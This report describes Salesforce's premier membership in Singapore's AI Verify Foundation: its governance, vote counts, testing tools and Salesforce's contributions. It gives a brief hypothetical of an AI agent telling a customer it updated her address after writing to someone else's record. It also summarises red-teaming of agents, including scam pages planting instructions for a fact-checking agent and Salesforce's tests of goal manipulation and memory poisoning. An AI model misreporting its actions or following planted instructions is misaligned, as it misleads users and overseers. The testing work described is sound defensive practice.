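# Salesforce's premier membership in Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

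## The AI Verify Foundation and Salesforce's entry in 2023

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit organisation in Singapore that develops open-source software and guidance for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, launched it on 7 June 2023. Seven organisations joined as premier members, including IMDA and the US business-software company Salesforce. Each premier member had a representative on the Governing Committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy. Several dozen other organisations joined as general members, without seats on the committee.

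### IMDA and the testing of AI

The government formed IMDA in 2016 by merging its telecoms and computing authority with its media authority. IMDA is a statutory board, a public body with its own founding law that answers to a ministry, in this case the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024. IMDA (2023) describes itself as both a promoter of the digital economy and a regulator that administers licences and codes of practice. AI Verify, the testing framework and toolkit the Foundation is named after, reflects both roles. A company can use it to win customers' trust, and the government can learn from the results what a workable standard might look like.

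Ordinary software testing checks whether a program works. Testing an AI system for governance purposes also checks whether the system, and the organisation behind it, live up to principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. For example, a bank that uses AI to score credit applicants might assure them that the model does not discriminate by race or gender. AI Verify gives the bank two ways to support that claim, which are detailed in *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. In a technical test, software compares the model's outputs with the true outcomes to measure bias against particular groups. A process check is a documented answer to a question about conduct, such as whether the bank had a strategy for choosing its measure of fairness.

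The bank does all of this itself, on its own computers, so neither the model nor the customer data has to leave its systems. The toolkit then produces a report that the bank can show to customers and business partners. The government's press release for the first version, MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), states that the toolkit defines no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The first version also had no pass marks. The report is therefore closer to a self-assessment in a standard format than to an independent certification.

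### Why tests and not a law

While Singapore was building AI Verify, the European Union was drafting its AI Act, a single law for AI across all sectors. Singapore's ministers preferred voluntary tests and have given several reasons.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in May 2022, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, gave the main argument for regulating gradually. She argued that a government that makes rules without understanding how the technology works puts itself in "a very difficult position", and that it does better to legislate in pieces as its understanding grows. EDB's *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022), a Straits Times report republished by the country's Economic Development Board, quotes her comparing these pieces to building blocks that a government puts into play as they become available. A year later, IMDA made the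 same case more technically in the fact sheets that came with the Foundation's launch release, which Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* reproduces. It wrote that regulation cannot be effective until the tools and standards to support it are ready, and that most of these were still under development. IMDA also called hard regulation "premature" in slides from the same year that the international standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023) put online.

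A second reason is the variety of ways people use AI. When the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling asked in July 2023 whether Singapore might set up a body to regulate AI, the ministry answered that no one-size-fits-all approach would suit a technology with so many uses (MDDI, *MCI Response to PQ on Feasibility of Establishing Body*, 2023). In a later parliamentary reply, MDDI added that existing laws already deal with many of the harms. Employers that use AI tools must still meet the fair-employment requirements of the coming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams.

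Outside accounts show the commercial motives more clearly. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer describes a government that sees AI as a key to economic growth and does not want to stifle investment. It also calls Singapore a "price-taker" in AI rules, a country too small to set the terms that larger powers will follow, which helps to explain why IMDA built AI Verify around principles already accepted abroad. *Governing intelligence* (2025), a scholarly paper, attributes the approach to an older governing culture that relies on consensus between government and industry and on voluntary or "quasi" regulation. Teo has also been open about the link with growth. In MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025), she reasoned that once a technology does harm, people grow wary of it, and the lost momentum is hard to win back.

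Of these arguments, the one about readiness best explains why the Foundation exists. If rules have to wait for reliable tests, somebody must first build the tests. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* expresses the underlying bet well, which is that trust a company can demonstrate may partly substitute for a comprehensive statute. But the readiness argument has no natural end date. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in February 2026 that testing standards were "still developing", nearly four years after the first version of AI Verify.

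The position has since begun to change. In September 2026, Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation in a LinkedIn post, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower model development. By October, the government was looking at tougher safeguards for high-risk uses, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported. When Salesforce joined in 2023, that year's fact sheets explicitly stated that Singapore had no current intention of introducing general AI regulation.

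### From the pilot to the Foundation

Teo launched AI Verify as a pilot at that same Davos meeting in May 2022. IMDA had developed it with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, and called it a minimum viable product, a version with just enough features for early users to test and critique. Singapore already had a voluntary governance framework from 2019 and an accompanying self-assessment guide. A post about the pilot on the OECD's site described voluntary self-assessment as "a start" and verifiable claims as the next step.

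Ten organisations or partnerships had tested the pilot version or commented on it before the launch: Amazon Web Services, DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, the smaller firms UCARE.AI and X0PA.AI, and the technology-services company NCS together with the Land Transport Authority. Over the following year, the pilot drew interest from more than 50 companies, of which IMDA named Dell, Hitachi, IBM and UBS in its launch release. "Interest" is IMDA's word, and it does not necessarily mean that all 50 ran the toolkit on a product. Google, Microsoft and IBM therefore had some history with AI Verify before they became premier members. Salesforce is on neither list, though it may have been among the companies that IMDA did not name.

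When the Foundation launched, the toolkit's technical tests worked on models that classify things or predict numbers, mostly from tables and images. They could not handle the systems that companies were rushing to adopt after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which produced text and pictures. IMDA conceded that AI testing was in its infancy and that it needed outside experts. It therefore made AI Verify open source, so that anyone could read, use and extend the code, and set up an organisation around it. At the launch, Teo (2023) explained in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that developers, vendors and researchers could all contribute, and that their combined expertise would bring better testing tools. She compared safety mechanisms for AI to seatbelts and speed limits, which make people more confident about using the roads.

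The launch took place at ATxAI, a conference within the annual Asia Tech x Singapore event. The first premier members were IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Aicadium is the AI company of Temasek, Singapore's state investment firm, and Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has belonged to IBM since 2019. Five of the seven members were American technology companies, and the other two had ties to the Singapore state.

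Sources differ slightly on how many general members the foundation had at launch. The copy of the release on Microsoft's site gives "more than 50", while AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), distributed through a press-release service on launch day, gives "more than 60". Both list Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. The best available current figure is "180+", from *AI Verify & Testing Ecosystem*, an online guide by the Michigan firm Tech Jacks Solutions. That count may be unreliable, since the guide wrongly says the 2022 pilot began at Asia Tech x Singapore instead of Davos. If it is about right, the general membership has roughly tripled since launch.

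The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* sets out a three-part mission. The Foundation aims to foster a community that uses and develops AI testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices. It also aims to provide a neutral platform for collaborating and sharing ideas on testing and governing AI, and to build a network of advocates who spread AI testing through education, outreach and marketing.

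The same page describes the Foundation as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, the agency that created the toolkit. Companies can join this "neutral platform" but own no part of it. In 2023 IMDA was both its owner and one of its seven premier members. Official descriptions of what the other six would do varied. According to the launch release, premier members would set the strategic directions and development roadmap of AI Verify. Teo attributed that task to the Foundation as a whole, and called the companies "our ambassadors", who would gather a wider community around the project. The launch documents left open whether a company would mainly help decide what engineers built next or mainly lend the project its name and audience.

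### Salesforce and its reasons for joining

Salesforce sells subscription software that businesses use to track their dealings with customers, from sales calls to complaints. AI in such software handles personal data for thousands of client companies, so those companies have to trust it before their own customers do. The company's Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology works on the responsible design and use of its products. Salesforce cited that office among its credentials when it joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, another government-led body, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened.

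Salesforce has since staked much of its business on AI agents, which produce text but also take actions in other software, such as changing a customer record. It now presents its purpose as helping organisations become "agentic enterprises". Its main agent product, Agentforce, came out in 2024, the year after Salesforce joined the Foundation.

Salesforce also had business reasons to be on good terms with Singapore. In 2019 it chose the city for its first AI research hub outside the United States, and its customers there include Singapore Airlines and the ride-hailing company Grab, according to EDB's *Driving global Agentforce innovation from Singapore*. It did not give these ties as a reason for joining the Foundation.

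Salesforce's stated reasons for joining came from Kathy Baxter, then Principal Architect of its Ethical AI Practice. She had earlier worked as a user-experience researcher at Google, eBay and Oracle, according to her World Economic Forum profile, *Kathy Baxter*. Her statement is one of six in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, an annex to the launch release.

Baxter's first reason was partnership between the public and private sectors. She wrote that besides supplying the technical capabilities of AI, a company must help make it safe and inclusive by contributing to efforts led by governments, industry and society. Her next reason was open source, which she expected to "create a level playing field for all". She did not explain the phrase, but presumably she meant that a start-up can download the same tests as Google. Leaders in responsible AI could then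 "contribute resources and share learnings" for others to use. She concluded that all of this would help build public trust in AI.

She expanded on the point about inclusion at the conference, where she also sat on a panel about generative AI with speakers from Google, Anthropic and Stability AI. In the Straits Times article *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, Chia (2023) reported her saying that opening the discussion of guiding principles to more parties would give better representation than "picking the same handful of individuals" to decide. This is a fair argument for an open community with dozens of members, but it fits less well with a premier tier of seven.

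Two of the other companies were more concrete. Colin Tan, who ran IBM in Singapore, wrote that IBM supported the AI Verify framework in its own AI governance platform. Liu Feng-Yuan of Aicadium committed his company to developing technical audits of algorithms and third-party test labs for AI. The AI Verify Foundation has since launched an accreditation programme for outside testing firms. Red Hat's statement was somewhere in between, offering in general terms to help the adoption of testing frameworks through open-source technology.

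Baxter named no tool, dataset, staff time or sum of money that Salesforce would provide. Google's head of government affairs for the region and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, didn't name any for their companies either. Launch-day quotations are a poor guide to a firm's work plans, since a firm can promise nothing then and still send good engineers later. Baxter was the only one of the six signatories whose job title mentioned AI ethics; the others worked in general management, business development or government affairs.

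## What a premier member can decide

The AI Verify Foundation's Membership Charter gives votes on the Governing Committee only to the premier members' representatives. The launch documents were vague about how much the companies would decide. Both premier and general members sign a membership agreement that sets out their benefits and responsibilities, and the Charter prevails if an agreement conflicts with it.

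The main advantage of premier over general membership is the vote, since anyone can download the tools for free and the Charter provides for code contributions even from people whose employers have not joined. The Charter sets no fee, minimum contribution or length of term for premier members, and no criteria for choosing them, though the membership agreements may cover some of this. Salesforce's premier membership alone does not show that it has paid for or built anything.

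### The committee's powers

The Governing Committee consists of the premier members' representatives, a chair they elect, and any further representatives the chair appoints. These appointees, like observers, guests and the Foundation's staff, can attend meetings but cannot vote.

Under the Charter, the committee provides "guidance" on most subjects, including the Foundation's strategy and membership matters, which suggests that somebody else could decline its advice. It also promotes the Foundation and its community. The strongest power that a premier member shares in is over the product roadmap, the plan for which tools the Foundation develops, because the committee is responsible for "setting the direction" there. If the members disagreed about whether to work next on tests for chatbots or for AI agents, for example, the committee could vote on it.

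The committee's listed duties do not include approving a budget, hiring staff, appointing directors or judging any particular company's test results. Under the Charter, the Governing Committee is to form a Technical Committee "at an appropriate time" and define its duties. It is unclear whether it has done so.

The committee may invite guests or hold open community meetings, but its proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. An outsider who reads the roadmap therefore cannot tell which member wanted what. If Salesforce had argued for or against stricter tests of AI agents, the public would probably not know.

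### From seven premier members to nine

The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. An older version lists the original seven from the launch. AWS, Dell and Resaro, a firm that tests other organisations' AI systems, have joined since then.

Aicadium has left the premier tier but is still a member of the Foundation. In IMDA's launch annex, the company said it was "proud to be a premier member". The AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* now includes nearly the same statement, but calls Aicadium "a member". The new statement is undated and does not explain the change.

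Salesforce is very probably still a premier member. The current list is undated, but the same page describes the Foundation's accreditation programme for testing firms. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that Singapore announced the programme only in 2026, so the page has been updated since then. In an April report to the OECD on its AI practices, Salesforce (2025) called itself an "active member" of the Foundation but did not mention its tier or describe any activity.

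### Counting the votes

The Foundation aims to work by consensus, so its committee may seldom vote. When it does, each premier member's representative has one vote. The committee can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of these representatives attend, and each decision needs a majority. In 2023 there were seven representatives, so at least five had to attend, and if exactly five came, three votes could carry a decision.

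Amending the Charter is harder because the threshold is two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives, including those absent from the meeting. That was five votes out of seven in 2023 and is six out of nine now. The table shows the calculations for both membership lists, assuming that everyone at the meeting votes.

| | Seven premier members (2023) | Nine premier members (current list) |
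|---|---|---|
| Representatives needed for a quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Votes to carry a decision if only a quorum attends | 3 | 4 |
| Votes to carry a decision if everyone attends | 4 | 5 |
| Votes to amend the Charter | 5 | 6 |
| Absences that stop a meeting from deciding anything | 3 | 4 |

Salesforce cannot pass or block anything alone. At the smallest valid meeting today, it would need three allies. IBM has slightly more influence because it owns Red Hat and the Charter does not limit a corporate group to one vote.

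The American technology companies together have had enough votes to control the committee from the start. In 2023 there were five of them, exactly the number needed to hold a meeting and amend the Charter without IMDA or Aicadium. There are now seven, one more than they now need, so IMDA cannot block a decision with its vote alone. However, several of these companies are fierce competitors, and there is no evidence that they vote as a bloc.

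The committee can also vote electronically without meeting, but an electronic decision needs a majority of "all Governing Committee representatives". Read literally, this includes the chair's appointees, who cannot vote. If the chair had appointed four people to the committee of seven, there would be 11 representatives, and six of the seven voters would have to agree, although four would be enough at a full meeting. With seven appointees, a majority would be eight out of 14, so no electronic vote could pass. Today's committee of nine would reach that deadlock with nine appointees.

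The drafters probably meant to count only the representatives who can vote, which would make the threshold four of seven or five of nine. But the rules on quorums and amendments refer to representatives "appointed by the Premier Members", a more precise phrase that the drafters did not use here.

### The chair and the owner

If the committee cannot resolve a tie, the chair has a casting vote. Dr Ong Chen Hui was chair in May 2024, when she signed an agreement on AI safety benchmarks with MLCommons, an organisation that develops such tests (the AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*). Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page lists her as an assistant chief executive of IMDA and credits her with developing the AI Verify toolkit. It also calls her "Chair of AI Verify Foundation", but the page is undated, so it does not establish that she is still chair.

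The Charter does not specify whether the chair must be one of the premier members' representatives or can be an additional person. It is also unclear whether Ong has been IMDA's representative. In either case, having an official in the chair gives IMDA more influence than its single vote. At a meeting of six, IMDA would need the support of only two companies to force a three-three tie, which its official could then break. But the premier members elect the chair, and the companies have always had enough votes to choose someone else.

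IMDA's greater advantage is that it owns the Foundation. According to a footnote to the Charter, premier and general members are not "constitutional members" and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to members of a company limited by guarantee. Such a company, a common legal form for non-profit organisations, has no shareholders. Its legal members promise to pay a fixed amount if it closes with debts, and they have many of the powers that shareholders have in other companies, such as changing the constitution.

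Salesforce has none of those powers. It is a contractual partner with a vote on a committee, and even a majority of that committee could not sell or close the Foundation. The footnote describes the Foundation's relationship with "industry partners", so it presumably leaves IMDA's rights as owner intact. The Charter would give IMDA no veto if the eight companies outvoted it on the roadmap. But IMDA could presumably replace the Foundation's directors or rewrite its constitution, and the companies would have no vote on either.

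### Do the companies steer their own tests?

One worry is that companies are steering the tools that customers, and perhaps one day regulators, will use to judge them. The launch release gives this worry some support, since it gave the premier members a role in setting the roadmap. Some general members also hope for influence, even without a vote. One of them, BGA, wrote in its AI Verify Foundation statement that the Foundation lets companies "shape the way AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed".

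The Charter also has no rule on conflicts of interest. A representative whose employer sells AI agents, as Salesforce does, can vote on whether the Foundation should develop tests for agents. The most likely harm is that the committee would keep putting off an awkward test, which would be hard to notice because nobody would need to falsify a result.

Resaro's position is the most delicate because it evaluates AI systems for clients while it has a vote on the direction of public testing tools, at an organisation that accredits testing firms. April Chin, its co-chief executive, described the firm to the press as both "a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation" and "an independent AI assurance provider", according to TechNode Global. Accreditation is not among the committee's listed duties, though guidance on strategy could easily touch on it. There is no sign that Resaro has misused its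 seat, and a firm that tests AI should know better than most which tools are missing.

The opposite view is that the state keeps control and the companies only advise. IMDA owns the Foundation, and one of its officials has chaired the committee. The committee mostly provides guidance. The companies also have less to gain from weak tests than they would under a licensing system, because AI Verify is voluntary and the first version had no pass marks to lower. This last argument would be much weaker if Singapore made testing compulsory for high-risk uses.

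The licensing rules limit what any faction could achieve. The Charter requires all new code to be contributed and released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. Contributors must sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The licence also grants users the patent rights they need to use a contribution, so a company cannot donate a tool and later sue people for running it. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the toolkit's technical documentation.

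A company that loses a vote can still use the code to build the test it wanted, and it owns what it creates. A critic who finds the official tests too lenient can write stricter ones. Neither version would carry the Foundation's name, which may matter more than the code to a company that wants to reassure its customers.

On paper, the state appears to control everything except the roadmap, where the companies have a majority that IMDA could probably overcome only by using its powers as owner. The meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have ever used that majority against IMDA's wishes.

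### Who represents Salesforce

The best-documented link between Salesforce and the Foundation is Kathy Baxter, who gave the company's statement at the launch. Her World Economic Forum biography lists her as a member of "Singapore's AI Verify Foundation Advisory Council". The Charter does not mention an advisory council, but a seat on one would differ from a seat on the Governing Committee, because advisers normally make recommendations and do not vote.

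The title is probably a mistake. Baxter has also served on the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which advises the Singapore government and is separate from the Foundation. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), she listed the two separately, saying that she was on the government's council "as well as part of the AI Verify Foundation". Salesforce's biography of her, *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech* (2024), combines them in one phrase, calling her a member of the "Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data and AI Verify Foundation". Someone could easily have shortened that phrase to the name of a council that does not exist.

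It is not publicly known who holds Salesforce's seat on the Governing Committee. Baxter is the obvious candidate, since she had a role at the launch and described herself as "part of" the Foundation. But the Foundation's members are organisations, not individuals, so she may only have meant that Salesforce was a member.

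## What the AI Verify tools test and what Salesforce has contributed

When Salesforce joined the Foundation in June 2023, AI Verify could test a model that scored loan applicants, but it could not test a chatbot. The Foundation and IMDA have since added tools for the language models that power chatbots and have started work on AI agents.

### How an assessment runs

A company first chooses the AI system to test. It then picks a report template or designs its own report, which determines the tests and checklists it needs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. Staff upload the model file, test data and the correct answers for that data (the ground truth). The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* explains how to run the tests and fill in the checklists. The software runs the model on the test data and evaluates only its predictions, not its inner workings.

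The framework covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment. All 11 have process checks, but only fairness, explainability and robustness have technical tests in the standard report. Readers of the report therefore have only the company's own account of what it did for safety and security.

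One of the transparency process checks in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is whether the company has a policy on what it tells consumers about its AI. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", and the evidence is the policy document itself. A "Yes" means that the company has the document, but not necessarily that an outsider has read it.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a published sample for an invented lender, shows how little the format requires. Of 85 process checks, the lender answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the toolkit altered the input data to try to change the model's predictions, and accuracy fell from 50% to 26%.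 The explainability test ranked gender and race in the middle of the eight factors behind the predictions.

A real lender with these results would have a lot to fix, but it would still get a complete report because the toolkit has no pass mark. The main safeguard is that only unmodified reports may be called AI Verify reports, so a company cannot remove an embarrassing page and still use the name, although it can keep the whole report private.

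The current toolkit still tests only predictive models that use tables or images, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, and language models need a separate tool.

### A fairness test on sales leads

Suppose a company uses a model to predict which sales leads, or potential customers, will buy. The test data contains 100 actual buyers from each of two groups, A and B. The model flags 80 of the buyers in group A and 60 in group B.

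The true-positive rate is the share of real buyers that the model flags, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of buyers it flagged and FN is the number it missed. The rate is 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B, a gap of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.75. The model is twice as likely to miss a buyer in group B (40% against 20%). If sales staff call only flagged leads, a larger share of group B's buyers will never hear from the company.

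These figures don't cover the people who would not have bought. Suppose the data also contains 900 non-buyers from each group, and the model wrongly flags 180 of those in group A and 30 of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers flagged | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Non-buyers flagged | 180 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share of flagged leads who buy | 31% | 67% |
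| Share of all predictions that are correct | 80% | 93% |

The model now looks better for group B on two measures, although it still misses more of that group's buyers. For classification models, the toolkit offers eight such measures and a decision tree to help the company choose among them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) suggests the true-positive rate when the priority is not to miss good cases, but cautions that this measure is safer if a person can catch the bad cases that slip through. It also cites a mathematical result that no system can satisfy every desirable definition of fairness at once.

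The size of the gap is uncertain too. With only 100 buyers in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32. The records used as ground truth may also be skewed. If sales staff neglected group B for years, the records will contain few of its buyers, and a model that repeats this pattern could score well.

AI Verify leaves it to the company to decide whether a gap of 0.20 is acceptable. In the sample report, the toolkit recommends no further action if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable".

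### From predictions to language models

A prediction that a sales lead will buy can be checked against what the lead does, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many ways. The Foundation launched Project Moonshot in May 2024 to test language models and the applications built on them. Moonshot runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and supports red teaming. As an example of a local benchmark question, the Foundation gives a true-or-false question about whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice and braised chicken.

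For open-ended answers, Moonshot can use a second language model as the judge. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether an application discloses sensitive data, and Moonshot gives a grade from A to E. This grade is closer to an overall score than anything in the original toolkit, but the judge can be wrong. The Starter Kit notes that such judges may be inconsistent between runs or prefer longer answers, and recommends that human experts check a sample.

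In May 2025, IMDA extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI. The update changed the process checks but added no measurements. There are now 106 checks, up from 85 in the 2023 sample. Safety checks rose from 9 to 17 and transparency checks from 8 to 15, while fairness checks fell from 10 to 6.

The Starter Kit, which IMDA finalised in January 2026, gives companies a common method for testing whole applications. It covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. Testers first check the application's output. If something looks wrong or the stakes are high, they then test components such as the filter that screens answers or the search function that finds documents.

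IMDA tells each organisation to set its own threshold before testing, so that it cannot change it afterwards. It recommends allowing no failures for some known dangers, such as illegal content. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, though a single failure in a high-stakes case still requires investigation. IMDA also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may pass even though the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. This approach is much more demanding than the 2023 report format, but it is still voluntary and the company still sets the threshold.

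### Testing an AI agent

An agent can fail in ways that a tester who reads only the conversation would miss. For example, it might tell a customer that it has updated her address after entering the new address in someone else's record. The table shows how much of such a system each tool can test.

| Tool | What it adds | What it can test in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify toolkit (2022) | Measurements of predictive models | A scoring model that the agent consults, but not the agent |
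| Project Moonshot (2024) | Benchmarks and red teaming | What the agent writes, including under attack |
| Extended framework (2025) | Process checks for generative AI | Whether the company has documented its safeguards |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox (2025) | Outside testers for real applications | Whatever the company and tester agree on, including actions |
| Starter Kit (2026) | A common method for testing applications | Output, filters and resistance to hidden instructions |
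| Tester accreditation (2026) | A check on testing firms | Nothing directly |

The Sandbox grew out of a pilot in early 2025, in which the Foundation and IMDA paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's workflow. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) nevertheless concluded that testers of agents must look at the steps inside the application as well as the final output.

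One application in the pilot was CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp. Its agent reads screenshots, scans links and browses web pages, so a scammer could plant instructions on a page for it to read. The British firm Advai attacked it with 400 prompts from sources including two public benchmarks, then with 386 prompts that people had written for CheckMate. According to the Starter Kit, the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. An agent that handles refunds would presumably also need prompts written for it.

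In July 2025, IMDA announced that the Sandbox would cover AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). The Starter Kit left dedicated methods for testing agents to future work, and in January 2026 IMDA was developing separate guidelines for them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of that framework by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists the need to test whether agents carry out tasks correctly, follow policy and use their tools properly.

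### Who checks the results

The pilot required an outside tester, which removes one weakness of self-assessment. But IMDA and the Foundation asked only how the companies had designed the tests and what they had learned, not for the test results. This privacy probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means that the published case studies cannot show how often applications failed. In the Sandbox, companies can keep regulators out, and regulators who take part are not expected to offer assurance that an application complies with their rules.

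The Foundation's accreditation programme assesses firms that test AI systems on their technical skill, measured against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and on their finances, track record and capacity. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and the Foundation has since accredited a first batch of firms. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

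The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The assessment also excludes risks from connecting an AI system to third-party software. This is a serious gap for agents, because much of their danger comes from what they do in other software. Even with accreditation, a company still hires its own tester and can choose which system to test, limit the scope and keep a bad result private.

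### Salesforce's contribution to the tools

The best public evidence that Salesforce has helped with the tools is its name in the Starter Kit's acknowledgements. There, IMDA thanks more than 60 companies for giving feedback, joining programmes such as the pilot or supplying case studies, but does not say which company did what.

Salesforce most likely gave feedback on a draft, since it does not seem to have been in the pilot. The Foundation named all the testing firms, and Salesforce was not one of them. It did not name every organisation whose application was tested, but its descriptions of the unnamed ones, such as "European Insurer" and "High-tech Manufacturer", do not fit Salesforce.

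Of the eight companies that are premier members, IMDA thanks only IBM, Resaro and Salesforce in the Starter Kit. Even if Salesforce only commented on a draft, that would put it ahead of some of its peers on this document. The list is a crude measure, however, because it omits Microsoft even though IMDA recommends a Microsoft benchmark for testing resistance to hidden instructions. A footnote in the Starter Kit confirms that Salesforce was a premier member in January 2026 and puts the Foundation's total membership at more than 200.

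Other members' contributions are better documented than Salesforce's. Resaro tested two applications in the pilot, including an anti-money-laundering assistant that it checked with 400 samples. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* describes a Foundation event at which IBM's Anup Kumar spoke about the market for agents. The seven design partners and contributors that the Foundation credits for the launch of Moonshot include Singtel, DataRobot and MLCommons, but not Salesforce.

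Code contributions are harder to trace to a company because the Foundation develops its tools on GitHub, where programmers can contribute from personal accounts. A Salesforce engineer could have helped without the company getting credit. The Foundation's news page does not mention a tool or dataset from Salesforce.

Salesforce has material that might be useful, including a benchmark it built to compare language models on sales and customer-service tasks, using real business data and human judges. It has also released AuditNLG, an open-source safety library. The Starter Kit says developers lack benchmarks for their sectors, but it does not recommend Salesforce's benchmark.

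### Salesforce's own tests

Salesforce describes much more testing of its own products. In an April 2025 report, it told the OECD that its generative AI had undergone 19 internal and 2 external red-teaming exercises by September 2024. It reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in a marketing feature. In a project with a systems integrator (a partner firm that sets up software for clients), it cut biased outputs from 69% to 4%.

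The last result is impressive if it holds up, but Salesforce does not give the number of prompts, its definition of bias or the product involved. It does not say whether the second measurement used new prompts. If the team retested only the prompts it had just fixed, the 4% figure would make the product look better than it is. The count of exercises ends in the year Agentforce came out, so it is little evidence of how the agents have performed since.

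Salesforce describes security tests for Agentforce that examine agents' behaviour in more depth than the Starter Kit does. Its testers try to manipulate an agent's goals, poison its knowledge, exploit its memory and abuse the connections between agents. Employees from around the world also play customers with different backgrounds to find subtle bias, a method Salesforce calls "Trust Testing". Salesforce published no failure rates for these tests in the OECD report.

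Salesforce does most of this testing itself. It told the OECD in a report that all its testing takes place "within Salesforce", though elsewhere in that report it mentions outsourcing tests of two coding products and a research model. It also pays outsiders who find security flaws.

The OECD asked separately whether companies help develop or use international technical standards for assessing risk. In its answer, Salesforce names the NIST consortium but not AI Verify. Elsewhere in the report, it twice lists the Foundation among organisations it works with. Salesforce does not mention running the AI Verify toolkit or Moonshot, or completing the process checks, anywhere in the report, although it names other sources of metrics and security standards that it uses.

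Salesforce may use the tools without reporting it, but there are good reasons why it might not. In April 2025 the toolkit could not test generative AI, and the process checks for it came a month later. Moonshot was the Foundation's only tool designed for products like Salesforce's newer ones, and the company already had its own benchmarks and red teams. IMDA and NIST have also mapped their frameworks onto each other, so a US company that follows NIST's has less to gain from completing Singapore's checklist.

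## Salesforce's part in Singapore's AI governance frameworks

In January 2020, more than three years before Salesforce joined the Foundation, Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), thanked the company for feedback on voluntary guidelines for companies that use AI. A Salesforce employee has since sat on a government advisory council, and the company has commented on later guidelines. It has also sold software to a public body and launched a training programme with IMDA.

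### The Advisory Council

The government announced the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in June 2018 and named its 11 members that September, including people from Google, Alibaba and Microsoft. V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, led the council (Channel Asia's *Singapore's AI ethics council composition disclosed* (2018)). IMDA's fact sheet *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020) describes the council's role as helping the government consult interested parties on AI governance. The PDPC and IMDA, not the council, publish the frameworks.

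The council discussed a PDPC paper on responsible AI at its first meeting, on 30 November 2018, according to Scoop's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data*. The PDPC adapted that paper into its first governance framework, which it released less than eight weeks later.

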